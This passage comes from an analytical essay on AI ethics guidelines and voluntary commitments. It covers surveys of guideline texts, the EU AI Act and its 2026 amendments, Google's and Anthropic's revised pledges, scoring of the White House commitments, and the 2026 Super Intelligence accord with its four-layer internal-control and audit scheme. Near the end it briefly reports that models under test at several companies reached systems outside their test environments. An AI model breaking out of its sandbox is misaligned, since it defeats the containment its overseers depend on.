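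The dates do not fit the argument, because statements from 2015 to 2018 cannot have caused bans already in force in 2014. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, described a broad consensus for a ban, at least in Western countries, and cited a 1997 Council of Europe convention. The chapter also mentions that convention, but does not mention that it might explain the later agreement. Law probably had some influence on the ethics statements, since Brokowski observes that many of them referred to existing legal prohibitions.

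The consensus was also weaker than the chapter suggests. The 65% includes 11% that were explicitly open to allowing germline editing under certain conditions. The organisers of the 2018 summit opposed clinical trials then, but they also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. A more recent review, *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, describes the rules worldwide as fragmented and largely voluntary.

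One case might even suggest that legal force matters more than the number of people consulted. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited viable human embryos. China was one of four countries in the 2014 survey whose bans rested on guidelines, which Araki and Ishii considered less enforceable than laws. However, a single violation cannot show that a statute would have stopped him.

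The ethics statements may still have helped in ways that a survey of bans cannot measure, for example by preparing scientists to condemn He Jiankui quickly and almost unanimously. Brokowski also offers a better precedent for ethics documents that shape law. The Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report all influenced American regulations on research with human subjects. But these documents are weaker evidence for participation, since judges wrote the Nuremberg Code as part of their verdict on Nazi doctors.

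### Later studies of the texts

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents from 37 countries, nearly twice as many as Schiff and colleagues' 112. The team took most of them from two public repositories, read texts in five languages and sorted the contents under 17 principles. One member then reviewed all the coding to make it consistent. Most of the documents date from the boom that Schiff and colleagues had studied, with 129 from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone.

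The larger sample confirmed several of the earlier findings. Governments most often called for transparency (89.5% of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5%) and civil-society groups for fairness (88.2%). Corrêa and colleagues counted trustworthiness as part of reliability, so their result for companies is consistent with Schiff and colleagues' finding that companies emphasized trust. Only about 2% of the documents were mainly concerned with long-term risks. About half combined short-term and long-term concerns, but that category also included subjects such as job losses and environmental sustainability.

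Including more languages did little to change where the documents came from: 58 came from the United States, 24 from the United Kingdom and one from all of Africa. This somewhat supports Schiff and colleagues' view that poorer countries would be underrepresented even without the limit to English. But Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 African Union members had data protection laws, so those countries may have debated the same problems in other kinds of text.

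Corrêa and colleagues also found that about 98% of the documents proposed non-binding guidelines and 4.5% proposed binding regulation; some proposed both. Companies and NGOs cannot make law, but even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compared such guidelines with legislation. It studied 13 instruments from international bodies and hand-coded six texts, identifying 75 concepts, of which 18 appeared in all six. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, contained 59 of the 75 concepts, and the EU expert group's voluntary 2019 guidelines contained 51, so the number of concepts in a text is a poor guide to its legal force.

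Two other studies from 2026 examine the language of leading AI companies. In *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, Lee (2026) builds directly on the work of Schiff and colleagues but argues that researchers have paid too much attention to themes and too little to grammar. She plans to divide the governance documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into sentences and clauses and record whether each one assigns responsibility to the company, the AI system, its users or nobody in particular. For example, "our safety team will monitor risks" assigns responsibility to the company, while "risks will be monitored" assigns it to nobody. Language models will help label the text, and people will interpret the patterns. Lee also wants to test whether the documents rank competing values clearly enough to settle conflicts between them. Her three-page project report describes this design but has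 no results yet.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) reported results only for OpenAI in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They searched its public writing from December 2015 to July 2025 for "ethics" and related words, which appeared in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In 2024, the peak year, the web articles used "ethics" and its variants seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that used these ethics words most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used an ethics word in the body.

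Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI treated ethics as part of safety and alignment, and so gave less attention to questions about justice and society, and that their results show "significant ethics washing". The first conclusion is plausible, but word counts alone are weak evidence for it. An article on biased outputs or privacy may address an ethical problem without using the word "ethics", and Schiff and colleagues, who coded by topic, would have counted it. Wilfley and colleagues partly answer this objection by also tracking related terms and reading a selection of the texts. They found that OpenAI usually treated bias and harm in these texts as technical or reputational matters.

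These data do not establish ethics washing, because Wilfley and colleagues compared OpenAI's statements only with other texts, not with its conduct. OpenAI appears to advertise mostly safety, so a critic would have to check whether it keeps its safety promises. The researchers recommend next examining how such statements correspond to technical practice and regulatory compliance.

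## What the documents were expected to change, and what happened by 2026

In the last part of their 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues described six kinds of impact that AI ethics documents might have. The easiest to see was their influence on other documents. Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Commission all acknowledged NGO texts such as *Ethically Aligned Design* and the Montreal Declaration. Other governments wanted to distinguish themselves from other countries. Denmark argued in its strategy that Europe should not copy the United States or China, which it said invested heavily in AI with little regard for ethics. A document can also change the organisation that issues it, for instance through a new review process, tools against bias or different hiring. It can also affect outsiders, such as customers and other companies. Denmark, for example, proposed an ethics label to help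 consumers choose responsible businesses.

The other three kinds are broader. Documents may shape public discourse by making some problems more visible than others. A Finnish report on AI and work said that social policy would have to protect the most vulnerable, but that proposing such policy was outside the working group's mandate. Documents may also inform policy. Malta, for example, said that the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles would guide its strategy. Finally, documents may change the institutions around AI, including schools, research funders and new organisations such as the Partnership on AI.

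In 2020 Schiff and colleagues had good evidence only for the first kind, which they called "merely a preliminary form of impact". By 2022 they could point to some internal changes. SAP had proposed a steering committee and an advisory board for AI ethics. Microsoft had proposed "Responsible AI Champions" among its staff, an idea that the US Defense Department's AI centre then copied. Schiff and colleagues gave no example of a product that changed because of these committees and roles.

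### Five success factors

Schiff and colleagues argued that a document can be judged a success or a failure only by someone who knows its aim. A code that improves a company's brand but changes nothing inside the company has succeeded if the aim was to improve the brand. Similarly, a declaration may change public debate without leading to a law, which is a failure only if it was meant to produce one.

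They nevertheless suggested five features that might make a document more likely to achieve its purpose:

1. Engagement with law and governance. A text that discusses particular laws and standards is easier to translate into policy than one that states broad principles without context.
2. Specificity. A detailed recommendation is easier to act on. A British report asked a named body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to study a named model for sharing personal data securely. Intel recommended only that "robust" privacy rules should also apply to AI.
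3. Reach. Readers may value a widely cited document more highly. Some texts, like the Montreal Declaration, also collect signatures.
4. Enforceability and monitoring. An organisation that accepts costly scrutiny, especially from independent outsiders, is less likely to be merely signaling.
5. Iteration and follow-up. Plans to test or revise a document suggest that the organisation means to go on with the work.

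The list of factors does not fit well with the point about aims. Monitoring may help a document meant to change conduct, but it burdens one meant only to impress customers. A company that wants to hold off a law may do better with vague promises, which are harder to break. The reasons given for the fourth and fifth factors, and part of the reason for the first, concern how serious the organisation is more than what effects the document has.

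In the 2022 version, Schiff and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by applying the factors to "tangible impacts" rather than to whatever purpose the issuer had. They also dropped reach as a factor and added public participation in the drafting. They did not explain the change, but dropping reach makes sense because wide attention is partly a result of success.

Schiff and colleagues never tested the factors against outcomes. Monitoring plans were too rare or vague to score in the 2021 study, and they said this was arguably a finding in itself.

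### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an early experiment on whether a code changes the decisions of the people it addresses. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The ACM is a large professional association for computing, and its code covers software in general.

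The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 scenarios, about issues such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

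The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Of the 63 students, 19 recognised the story, and none of them said they would build the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to do so.

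McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might have revealed an effect, and that they had measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 34 students in the control group said yes when asked whether to take company code home on a personal drive. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

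Hagendorff cited the experiment as evidence that codes have virtually no effect. Schiff and colleagues replied that the findings "may seem troubling" but do not prove that ethics codes lack value. They did not elaborate, but the experiment's design supports their point. The experiment tested whether reading a code changes an individual's answers on a questionnaire. Most of the impacts Schiff and colleagues list work through organisations and governments, so a questionnaire cannot capture them.

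### The EU guidelines and the AI Act

The clearest case of such an impact is the guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in April 2019, which had most of the suggested features. They drew on the EU's law of fundamental rights and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. According to the European Commission, members of an online forum of more than 4,000 people gave detailed feedback, and the group spent part of an extra year piloting the guidelines. In July 2020 the group presented a checklist based on them, but developers were to use it to assess their own systems, so the guidelines lacked enforcement.

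The Commission proposed a law in 2021. It has said that the seven requirements guided its work on legislation, and the preamble of the resulting AI Act names the guidelines and lists all seven. The Act also includes some of the "red lines" whose removal Metzinger had criticised. Under a category of "unacceptable" risk, it bans the social scoring of citizens and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not cover autonomous weapons, which were also on Metzinger's list.

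It is harder to say how much of this the guidelines caused. The Commission can propose EU laws, so a text it had ordered had a better route into legislation than any document from a company or NGO. Schiff and colleagues observed in 2020 that some documents carry more authority than others, but did not include authority among their five factors, though in this case it may have mattered more than any of them.

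The Act is only partly in force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, it will take full effect in 2028. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell users they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

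*EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE, adds that the Omnibus simplifies obligations for smaller organisations and extends the restrictions on harmful uses, such as intimate deepfakes made without consent. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gained time.

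The fear that ethics would replace law has therefore not come true in the EU, although the main duties for high-risk systems will take effect more than eight years after the guidelines. This outcome doesn't show what the industry members wanted in 2019, and some may have hoped that voluntary guidelines would make a law unnecessary.

### Revised promises at Google and Anthropic

Google's 2018 AI Principles were mostly general, but they listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Outsiders could compare Google's contracts with this list, but the principles gave them no power to enforce it. Google's 2019 advisory council closed before it could advise on anything. In 2020, Schiff and colleagues called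 it an open question whether Google's governance proposals had gained credibility.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, the company promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons or surveillance as such. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

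Google withdrew the promise after more than six years, but the company may still have meant it in 2018, since companies can change their minds. The deletion also makes it harder to accuse Google of ethics washing, at least as Biddle and colleagues define it, because a company that no longer promises to avoid weapons work can take on such work without contradicting its advertising.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar change a year later. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it had committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards.

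This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals take its place. But the competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing.

Both cases complicate the fifth success factor, plans for revision, which Schiff and colleagues took as a sign that an organisation would carry out its commitments and improve on them. Google had said in 2018 that its list might evolve, and Anthropic had always treated its policy as something it would update. Each company then dropped its promise by revising the document. A plan to revise a document is more reassuring if someone outside the company has a say in any change that weakens it.

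### Ethics under competitive pressure

Both companies gave competition as a reason. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition can also weaken ethical oversight while the public commitments stay in place. He calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing. The organisation has ethics teams and review procedures, and may be sincere about them, but they have little influence on what it releases.

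Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, press reports and academic work. He examines each company's ethics structures, their authority over decisions, competitive pressure, opportunities to raise concerns, and the outcome. He discusses Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and argues that spreading oversight across many departments made it visible but weak. He also points to the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI. He concludes that ethics teams in all four companies had more visibility than authority, and recommends that reviewers have the power to delay a release.

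The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Frimpong acknowledges that he did all the coding himself and used only public sources, without interviews or internal records. He also chose companies partly because they had documented controversies and strong competitors. He included no company that faced little competition, and none that kept its oversight strong despite facing a lot, so the comparison cannot show that competition was the cause. The Microsoft case is especially weak because he found less visible evidence of conflict there but still treated it as support for his argument.

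He also writes that none of the four had publicly abandoned its ethical commitments. His account of Google does not mention the 2025 revision, in which Google openly withdrew a commitment.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". They had reach and a stated link to future law, but nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

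*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the team then discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The two figures differ because of Palantir, which the paper lists among the companies with a score of zero but gives full marks in its detailed results.

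These figures may understate or overstate what the companies did. A zero may mean only that a company published nothing, and the companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. They may also have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But some points were easy to get. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they could meet most of the commitment on labelling such content without doing anything. Meta got a point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

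We also cannot tell from the scores what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mean that a company kept a promise to do what it was already doing, which is little evidence of the promise's effect or the company's motive for making it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and require enough disclosure for the public to check them.

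The voluntary commitments were supposed to lead to action, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order was later rescinded, while the commitments formally remained.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

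1. Each company sets up internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's statement that models should not break into other systems responds to real incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models being tested reached systems outside their test environments.

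The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on monitoring, which was the factor those commitments most clearly lacked. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and that arrangement alone does not let the public check anything. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

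The usual suspicion that companies make such promises to hold off regulation is less convincing when the government does not want to regulate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies may still have hoped to weaken the case for a law in Congress or under a later president, but the accord is not evidence of that.

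The accord originally had no deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline before any auditor has examined a model.
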